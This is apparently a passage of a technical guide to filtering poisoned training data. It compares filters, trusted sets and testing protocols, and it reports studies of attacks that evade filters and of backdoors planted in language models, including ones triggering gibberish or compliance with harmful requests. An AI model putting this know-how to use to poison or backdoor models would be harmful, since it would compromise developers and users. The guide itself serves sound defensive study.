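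A stronger penalty can still help the loss defence, because poison that the model can no longer fit gets a high score. The best amount of regularisation therefore depends on the filter, and it also depends on the attack. When the penalty was a tenth of the expected value, the influence attack caused less than 10% error against the sphere defence, but the min-max attack still caused 22%.

### When the attacker guesses the training method wrong

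The defender may not train the model the way the attacker expects. Koh and colleagues tested two such changes on Enron without altering the poison. In one test, the defender went through the data only once, so training stopped before reaching the best-fitting model. In the other, the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss.

All three attacks remained effective against the sphere, slab, SVD and k-NN defences, but the loss defence greatly reduced the damage. The attacker had chosen poison that would have a low loss under one model, and the defender had trained a somewhat different one.

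This makes the loss defence more useful than the main results suggest, if the attacker can't predict the training procedure. An unsure attacker can keep the poison's loss further below the expected threshold. The min-max attack, which limited loss more strictly than the KKT attack, was more robust when the defender increased the regularisation.

In these tests the attacker still knew the clean training data and the test set, so the results don't show how well the attacks would work for an outsider who had to collect similar emails and guess at the rest.

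### Defences the study left out

Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately. Using all five together would probably not stop these attacks, because the attacker designed the poison to pass all of them. Combining the filters could also remove a lot of clean data. If each filter removed a different 5% of every class, the defender would lose a quarter of the training data. If the filters also missed all the poison on Enron, the poison's share of the training data would rise from 2.9% to 3.9%.

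They didn't test RONI. On average, each of the 124 poisoned emails adds fewer than two mistakes in 1,035 messages, but in RONI's small training sets one extreme message might do visible harm. Grouping could then work against the attacker, because if RONI rejected one poisoned message, it would probably reject its near-copies too.

The comparison did not include feature squeezing either. For email, a defender could squeeze the features by recording only whether each word occurs, not how often. That would remove extreme word counts, but an attacker who knew about it could search for poison among messages represented in the same way.

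All the filters in the study were automatic. A poisoned email is a list of word counts, which need not match any sentence a person would write. A human reader might find some of the messages absurd, but few organisations could read every message in a large training set.

### How much poison a chosen model requires

With the KKT attack, an attacker can begin by choosing a target model. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, developed a more reliable way to steer training towards that target. Their attack adds one poisoned example at a time, each time picking one that the target model fits much better than the current model does. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, they prove that adding enough examples brings the trained model as close as desired to any model that training could produce.

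On linear classifiers with the hinge loss, this newer attack and the KKT attack raised overall error by similar amounts. With the logistic loss, the newer attack did far more damage. After 181 poisoned examples on Dogfish, it reduced accuracy to 72.5%, while the KKT attack left accuracy at 99.5%. Switching to the logistic loss to stop the KKT attack would therefore have given little protection against the newer one.

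Suya and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the poison needed to produce a given model. If the attacker adds less than this, some other model has a lower total loss, so training won't produce the attacker's model. For one hinge-loss model with about 5% error on the handwritten 1s and 7s, their attack needed 1,737 poisoned examples, and no attack could succeed with fewer than 874, which is 6.7% of the clean data. An attacker limited to 3% could not produce that model even without a filter, though a different model with the same error might need less.

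The attacker may also want errors in only one group of people. Using census records, the researchers chose a group whose members had all been correctly classified as low-income. With 1,866 poisoned examples, about 12% of the clean data, they reduced the classifier's accuracy on that group to 0.5%. Producing a model that close to the attacker's target model required at least 1,667 poisoned examples, so the attack was nearly as efficient as possible.

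None of these experiments included a filter. Suya and colleagues expect that a filter could increase the amount of poison needed by limiting which examples the attacker can use. The same balance of pushes on the weights explains why. Suppose, at the attacker's chosen model, the clean data and the penalty together push the weights away with an average force of 0.06. If each allowed poisoned example can push back with a force of at most 2, the attacker needs at least 3% poison. A filter that lowers this maximum to 1 raises the minimum to 6%.

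*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends this idea by deriving a threshold for the fraction of poisoned data needed to produce a chosen model. Its attack selects poisoned points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data, and it outperformed earlier attacks both with and without several defences. The paper acknowledges that the attack assumes a lot of knowledge about the victim, and that defences which adapt to it might stop it.

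### Neural networks

The two-point theorem relies on a convex loss, for which there is a single best model, found where the training points' gradients cancel out. A neural network can have many solutions, and training may reach a different one each time. Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tried the improved min-max attack on neural networks and found it had very little effect. They then built an attack that uses a second network to produce all the poisoned images together, taking into account how training on them will change the victim network. The images keep their labels and look much like the originals.

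The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost with 3% poison. The last two columns show the drop under the new attack after a filter removed 3% of the training data. Sever is a filter that looks for examples whose gradients stand out from the rest.

| Model and data | Accuracy without poison | Lost to min-max | Lost to new attack | With loss defence | With Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
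| Logistic regression, ten digits | 92.35% | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.13 |
| Simple network, ten digits | 98.04% | 0.22 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.32 |
| Convolutional network, ten digits | 99.13% | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | not tested | 4.29 | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | not tested | 5.54 | not tested | not tested |

The loss defence made almost no difference to the networks, and Sever removed only about an eighth of the damage. Lu and colleagues hadn't designed the poison to stay within either filter's limits, so an attacker who did might do even better. They suggest that evading Sever would probably require adding a constraint to the attack.

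The losses are much smaller than those on Enron, but they aren't always negligible. On CIFAR-10, the error of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, rose from about 5% to nearly 11%. Flipping labels, by contrast, hardly affected the networks that recognise digits, whose accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points even when the attacker added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones.

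The attacker knew the training data and the victim's design, but not the test images. The attacker did not always need to know the exact design. Poison prepared for the convolutional network lowered the simple network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison made specifically for it, but poison prepared for logistic regression lowered it by only 0.12 points.

These results don't show that neural networks are safe from indiscriminate poisoning. Finding the most damaging poison is a harder optimisation problem for a neural network than for a linear model, and better methods may increase the damage. The results also don't cover targeted or backdoor attacks.

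### Adaptive tests of newer filters

The developers of two 2026 defences tested adaptive attacks against their own filters. In both cases, some attacks got much more of the poison through.

The attackers in the *TraceGuard* experiments knew how the filter worked and changed the images, the wording or both. When they changed both in a backdoor attack called BadCLIP++, using four alternative phrasings, the filter found only 1% of the poison. But the changes also reduced the attack's success rate without a filter from 87% to 8%.

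The attacker gained overall with another attack, TGB. The filter found about 13% of the poison, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. A low detection rate alone therefore does not show that an adaptive attack has worked. The researchers also needed to measure how effective the altered poison was without a filter.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) defends text-summarisation models with a filter that scores examples by their estimated influence on the model. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter normally found 90.4% of the poison. This fell to 73.8% when the attacker chose poison with a wide range of influence scores. Out of 1,000 poisoned examples, the filter would then miss 262 instead of 96.

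The defence also includes a separate check on the trained model, which still detected every poisoned model. The average score was 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5, a fairly small margin, so an attacker who also tried to lower that score might succeed. At least one of the two checks worked against each of the other adaptive attacks tested.

An attack may also pass a filter because its poison already resembles normal training data. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a targeted attack on malware detectors that exploits disagreements between antivirus software and the detectors. The poisoned files are valid programs whose features lie close to those of normal training data. Average attack success rates remained between 82% and 87% against several defences, including filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. A few defences did better on particular detectors, but none worked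 consistently.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

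## Choosing a filter, setting its threshold and testing it

Every defence misses some kind of poison, so the choice depends mainly on which attack the defender expects and which data they can trust. The table lists the k-NN defences separately because they test for different things.

| Defence | What it examines | What it assumes | What it needs | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
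| RONI | The effect of one example on accuracy | A harmful example does measurable damage alone | Mostly clean data for training and validation; targeted RONI also needs the target | Several training runs per example | Poison that works as a group, backdoors, most targeted attacks |
| Sphere and slab | Distance from the class centroid | Harmful poison lies far out | Class labels, and ideally centroids from clean data | Simple arithmetic | Poison inside the limits, especially where classes overlap |
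| Loss | How badly a model fits an example | The model won't learn to fit the poison | Labels and a guess at the amount of poison | One extra training run, or a few | Repeated poison, including many backdoors |
| k-NN distance | Distance to the k-th neighbour | Poisoned examples are isolated | A k larger than any cluster of poison | A neighbour search | Clusters, and ordinary examples with wrong labels |
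| k-NN relabelling | Agreement with the neighbours' labels | Close neighbours share a label | Mostly correct labels; trusted examples to choose k | A neighbour search | Groups of wrong labels placed together |
| Deep k-NN | The same agreement, in a network's features | Poison lies among clean examples of another class | Mostly correct labels and a clean feature network | One pass through the network and a neighbour search | Poison that outnumbers the target's class |
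| Feature squeezing | Nothing; it coarsens every input | The poison depends on fine detail | Trusted examples to choose the method | Some loss of accuracy | Wrong labels, visible triggers, patterns built to survive |

These weaknesses exist even when the attacker knows nothing about the defence. An adaptive attacker can usually do more damage.

### Which attack to prepare for

Defenders can often work out what an attacker could change more easily than what the attacker wants. Security companies, for example, collect files that anyone can submit, then label them with antivirus software. NIST gives this as a realistic case of clean-label poisoning, since the attacker controls the files but not the labels. Correcting suspicious labels would do little to protect such a company, but it could help a company that buys its labels from outside contractors.

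A defender worried about an indiscriminate attack has the most options. NIST points out that these attacks usually cause a drop large enough to notice in ordinary performance measures, so the defender can compare each new model with the previous one on trusted data. For a linear classifier, the sphere and slab defences are a sensible start because they take little computation and remove the most extreme examples. For regression, TRIM or iTrim is a better choice.

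A targeted attack does not show up in overall accuracy. Deep k-NN has the best record of the five defences when the attacker can only make small changes to images and the defender has a feature network that the attacker couldn't influence. NIST calls targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against and recommends combining data sanitization with access controls and checks on where the data came from. It also mentions differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model but can lower accuracy.

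NIST says that filters work better against backdoors when the poison makes up a relatively large share of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks. A filter that removes high-loss examples may also keep backdoor examples that the network learns quickly. These limits are a reason to test the finished model too when backdoors are the main concern.

### How pure a trusted set has to be

A defender can use a trusted set of verified examples to fit the detector, choose its threshold and check the trained model. Defences differ greatly in how many of these examples they need. Han and colleagues list two defences that use 100 and three that use 1,000. Another, De-Pois, uses a fifth of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

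A few poisoned examples in the trusted set can ruin a defence. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) mixed poisoned examples into the trusted sets of five defences.

| Defence | Measure | Result with a clean trusted set | Poison added to the trusted set | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Skill at recognising poisoned models (50% is guessing) | 99.92% | 10 of 1,000 | 62.78% |
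| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy of the trained model | 91.18% | 20 of 100 | 81.84% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic decline with less than 1% poison in the trusted set, which is strictly true only of I-BAU, at 0.8%. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1% and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, while MW-Net lost about nine percentage points of accuracy at 20%.

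The frequency detector is the most similar of the five to the filters in the first table, and a single poisoned image disabled it. If 1% of a collection is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

### Checking images by eye

Manual inspection helps much more against wrong labels than against altered images. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators from three labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. They tested 16 attacks, with three annotators for each.

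The annotators caught about 92% of the poison when the attacker had changed only the labels, about 89% when the attacker had changed both labels and images, and less than 14% when the attacker had changed only the images. The last figure comes from the 15 of the 48 annotators who inspected image-only attacks. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have caught 10% of the poison, so these annotators did barely better than chance.

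They also flagged about 9% of the clean images. If the defender keeps only the images an annotator accepts, the poisoned share of the set falls from 10% to about 1% for wrong labels, but only to about 9.5% for subtly altered images. About 1% poison was still enough to defeat the frequency detector.

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people might do better with larger images. Zeng and colleagues tested only this data set and suggest that later work should study image resolution.

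### Finding clean examples automatically

Choosing a trusted set automatically is easier than filtering in one respect, because the defender doesn't have to find all the clean examples. A few hundred may be enough if they are all clean. But Zeng and colleagues found that five existing methods often chose worse sets than random selection.

One of these methods assumes that poisoned images have a low loss early in training, so it picks the images with the highest loss as clean. This makes sense for a backdoor that the network learns quickly. When the researchers instead gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, about 90% of the images the method picked as clean were mislabelled.

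Their own method, Meta-Sift, assumes that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It therefore looks for a split of the training set in which a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other:

1. Train a model on all the data for one pass.
2. Train a second, small network that gives each example a weight based on its loss. Adjust the weights so that a model trained on the heavily weighted examples does badly on the rest.
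3. Repeat with several models, and score randomly rotated, cropped and blurred copies of the images.
4. Average the weights and keep the examples with the highest ones in each class.

For all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift picked 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. With a trusted set chosen this way, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of the poison from one backdoor attack. It caught 89.3% with a truly clean set and 44.9% with a randomly chosen one.

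Meta-Sift is much better at finding clean images than poisoned ones. Han and colleagues used its ranking as a filter by discarding the 1,000 images ranked least likely to be clean. This removed an average of between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisoned images, depending on the attack. Meta-Sift can therefore identify some examples that are almost certainly clean, but it leaves most of the poison in the middle of the ranking.

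The set Meta-Sift selects also has to stay small. On a traffic-sign dataset, selections of more than about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data, began to include poison from an attack that alters only the images. The tests used existing attacks that had not been adapted to Meta-Sift. A defender who can photograph or write a few hundred examples should still prefer those to a selected set.

### Which features to score

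How well a distance-based filter works depends on the features it uses to measure distance. Distance in raw pixels can expose one attack but miss another. Zeng and colleagues selected the images closest to their class average in pixel space. For a backdoor with a smooth trigger, this selection contained only 9% as much poison as a random one. For a backdoor that uses a small patch, it contained 11% more poison than a random one, presumably because a small patch barely changes an image's distance from the average.

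Filters for clean-label images usually work better on a neural network's internal features than on pixels. The network should ideally be trained on other data, and it has to suit the task. Han and colleagues reused features learned from everyday photographs and warn that these may work less well on medical images.

Filters that use a model's internal features can also fail. NIST cites a study of malware detectors in which two such filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, were ineffective against clean-label backdoors, although both had worked on images.

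For text, the defender also has to decide which part of each example to score. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on a set of mathematics questions and answers with 5,040 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones. Most combinations of filter and scored text found no poison. The best result came from CVDD, an anomaly detector, when it looked only at the answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of removals that are poisoned, was 0.378. A filter that removed 100 examples would get that score if about 38 of them were poisoned.

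The researchers also asked a language model to judge each example for quality and safety, but this worked poorly too. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary, relevant training data, so the filters could not reliably identify them by unusual wording or harmful content.

### Setting the threshold

A defender with a trusted set can choose a score that only 5% of the trusted examples exceed and remove every training example that scores higher, instead of removing a fixed share of each class.

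In the earlier example with 5,000 clean spam messages and 300 poisoned ones, removing 5% of the class always left some poisoned messages in the training data. A threshold set on trusted messages would remove about 250 clean messages and every poisoned message that scores above it, which could be all 300.

The trusted set has to be large enough to place the threshold accurately. With 100 trusted examples, only five are in the top 5%, so the actual false positive rate could easily be 3% or 7%. With 1,000, it would usually be within about one percentage point of 5%. The trusted examples also need to resemble the clean training data, or the threshold will be wrong even if nothing is poisoned.

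How strict a filter should be depends on how much the removed data would help the model and how much poison is likely. A defender can estimate the first by training models at several thresholds and measuring their accuracy on trusted examples. On data that resists poisoning, such as the handwritten 1s and 7s, even a mild filter may lose more accuracy by removing clean data than it saves by removing poison.

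### What filtering does to rare groups

A filter that removes 5% of the clean data can remove far more than 5% of a small group. For example, suppose a class has 10,000 clean examples, 9,500 from a majority group and 500 from a minority group. The filter measures one feature, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The class centroid lies close to the majority's average because the majority supplies nearly all the examples. The table shows what happens when the filter removes the 500 examples furthest from the centroid.

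| Distance between the two groups' averages | Majority examples removed | Minority examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| 2 | 300 (3%) | 200 (40%) |
| 4 | 71 (0.7%) | 429 (86%) |

This class contains no poison. The minority examples score highly only because they differ from most of the data. The damage may also be hard to see in overall accuracy. If the error rate on the minority rises from 10% to 30%, the error rate for the class rises by only one percentage point.

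The evidence that this happens in practice is mostly indirect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, quote a warning by other researchers that careless filters are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". But that warning is about removing offensive material from web data, and isn't a measurement of poison filters. The closest measurement is probably the federated-learning test of RONI, in which the rule would have rejected nearly all the honest clients because each held an unusual part of the data.

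A defender who knows which group each example belongs to should count removals by group and measure the final model's accuracy on each one. Setting a separate threshold for each group, so that all lose the same share, gives the attacker an obvious place to put poison. For example, if the attacker adds 50 poisoned examples to a minority group of 500 and the filter removes 5% of the group, at least 22 poisoned examples remain.

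Such an attack is plausible: NIST describes subpopulation attacks, which make a model fail on one group of inputs and require poison in proportion to the group's size. A safer compromise may be to have people review the minority examples that the filter flags, at least where the main worry is wrong labels. In the table's middle row, that means checking 200 examples.

### Combining filters

Combining several filters catches more poison, but each one adds false positives. If three filters each remove 5% of the clean data and their mistakes are independent, together they remove about 14%. To keep the total near 5%, each filter could remove only about 1.7%, which would make each one easier to evade.

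The defender could instead remove only examples that at least two of the three filters flag. This reduces the share of clean data removed to about 0.7%, but an attacker then has to get past only two filters. In practice, several filters tend to flag the same unusual clean examples, so the true figures depend on the data.

A second filter is most useful when it relies on a different assumption from the first. For a linear classifier, adding the sphere defence to the slab defence therefore helps more than adding the loss defence. Combining filters doesn't help much against an attacker who has designed the poison to pass them all.

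*TraceGuard* presents a more flexible combination for images with captions. It ranks the examples in different ways, looks for patterns that the suspicious ones share, and uses those patterns to decide how many to remove, so the defender doesn't need to know the amount of poison. It suppressed a wide range of attacks in tests with 19 configurations. But it also removed clean examples from data sets that contained no poison, and its results depended on the network that supplied the features.

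### Small attacks on very large data sets

Most of the filtering experiments described so far poisoned about 1% or more of the data. An attack on web data can poison a far smaller fraction. Large image collections often consist of a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. When a domain name expires, someone else can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

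Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of some 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. In a simulated attack, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, and made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The attack worked even though they couldn't change the captions. They searched for signs that someone had already used this method and found none.

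Language models seem to be similarly exposed. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest experiments on this question up to then in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), using more text for the larger models, up to 260 billion tokens.

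Each model received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern held when an existing model was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

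This doesn't hold for every attack. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, not the number of examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of those backdoors.

Filtering is even less efficient in a larger collection than in the earlier example with a million documents. Suppose a collection has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter that removes 5% of the collection and catches every poisoned document discards 5 million documents, only 0.005% of which are poisoned. For at least half of the removed documents to be poisoned, a filter that catches all 250 could flag at most 250 clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.00025%.

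Such a filter may still be worth using if the defender can spare 5 million documents. It doesn't have to catch all the poison, since 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work in the experiments. But the attacker can compensate by adding more. The attacker needs 500 documents to get 250 through a filter that catches 50% of the poison, 2,500 if it catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. A filter that catches only 50% would therefore hardly hinder an attacker who can generate text automatically.

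A perplexity filter that scored short passages would probably flag the gibberish documents, because they contained hundreds of randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues also built a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, but the poison for it could consist of normal sentences.

Companies that train language models already discard a lot of low-quality web text, and this may remove poison by accident. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers attackers who add text to web pages they don't own. Its HalfLife analysis checks whether such text remains after crawling, text extraction and quality filtering. Earlier studies concentrated instead on sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection.

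### Testing a filter

Before relying on a filter, a defender can poison a copy of the data and see what happens:

1. Decide in advance how much clean data and accuracy the filter may cost, and what attack success rate is acceptable.
2. Prepare two versions of each attack, one by an attacker who doesn't know about the filter and one by an attacker who does.
3. Choose several amounts of poison, including none, and several thresholds.
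4. For each combination, train one model on the filtered data and another after removing the same number of examples from each class at random. Also train a model on the unfiltered data.
5. Record the poisoned and clean examples removed, the attack success rate, and the accuracy overall and for each group.
6. Repeat with different targets or triggers and fresh training runs.

The defender should also test the adaptive attacker's poison without the filter, because changes that hide the poison can weaken it. For very large data sets, the defender should vary both the number and the percentage of poisoned examples, since either may determine whether an attack works.

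The random control is necessary because some attacks fail after losing only a few poisoned examples. If the attack success rate falls from 80% to 40% with the filter and to 45% with random removal, the filter is little better than random removal. Draganov and colleagues included a control that removes a random 10% of the data, while *TraceGuard* matched its controls to the number of examples the filter removed. Matching is better because both models then train on the same amount of data.

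Draganov and colleagues also tested defenders with different amounts of knowledge. Some knew only that an attack was possible, and others knew exactly how it worked and what it was for. Real defenders are unlikely to know that much, but the comparison is useful because if a filter fails even with full knowledge of the attack, adjusting its threshold probably won't make it work.

Reporting how many examples a filter removes, along with attack success, distinguishes a precise filter from a wasteful one. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, EPIC would sometimes look as good as SAGE if only attack success were reported.

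The number of trials limits what the test can establish. If no attack succeeds in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If none succeeds in 100 trials, the upper limit is 3%.

Running these tests with three amounts of poison plus a clean set, three thresholds and two kinds of attacker requires training 49 models per repetition, or 980 for 20 repetitions. A defender with a large model would have to run most of the tests on a smaller one and confirm only the most important results at full size.

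### Measures to use alongside a filter

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups poisoning defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Filters act before training, so defences that act during or after it can catch some of the poison that filters miss. Checking where the data came from can also stop some poison from reaching the filter.

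Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. The maintainer of a data set can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and users can reject files that don't match. Six of the ten data sets that Carlini and colleagues examined have adopted the checks they recommended. But these checks can produce many false alarms. Within months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its 408 million images (43%) had changed noticeably. An exact hash would have rejected all of them, though the researchers found nothing malicious in the samples they inspected. A matching hash also can't show that a file was clean when the maintainer first collected it.

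A gradient-based filter such as Sever can back up the others, but in tests by Lu and colleagues it undid only about an eighth of the damage to neural networks.

Deep Partition Aggregation, which NIST lists among the certified defences, divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote of their predictions. Each added example can affect only one model. If the vote among 100 models is 70 to 30, an attacker who adds up to 19 examples can't change the result. The winning prediction would need to lead by more than 500 votes to guarantee protection against 250 added documents. That would require more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data. Training that many models may be practical for a spam filter, but is hardly practical for a large language model.
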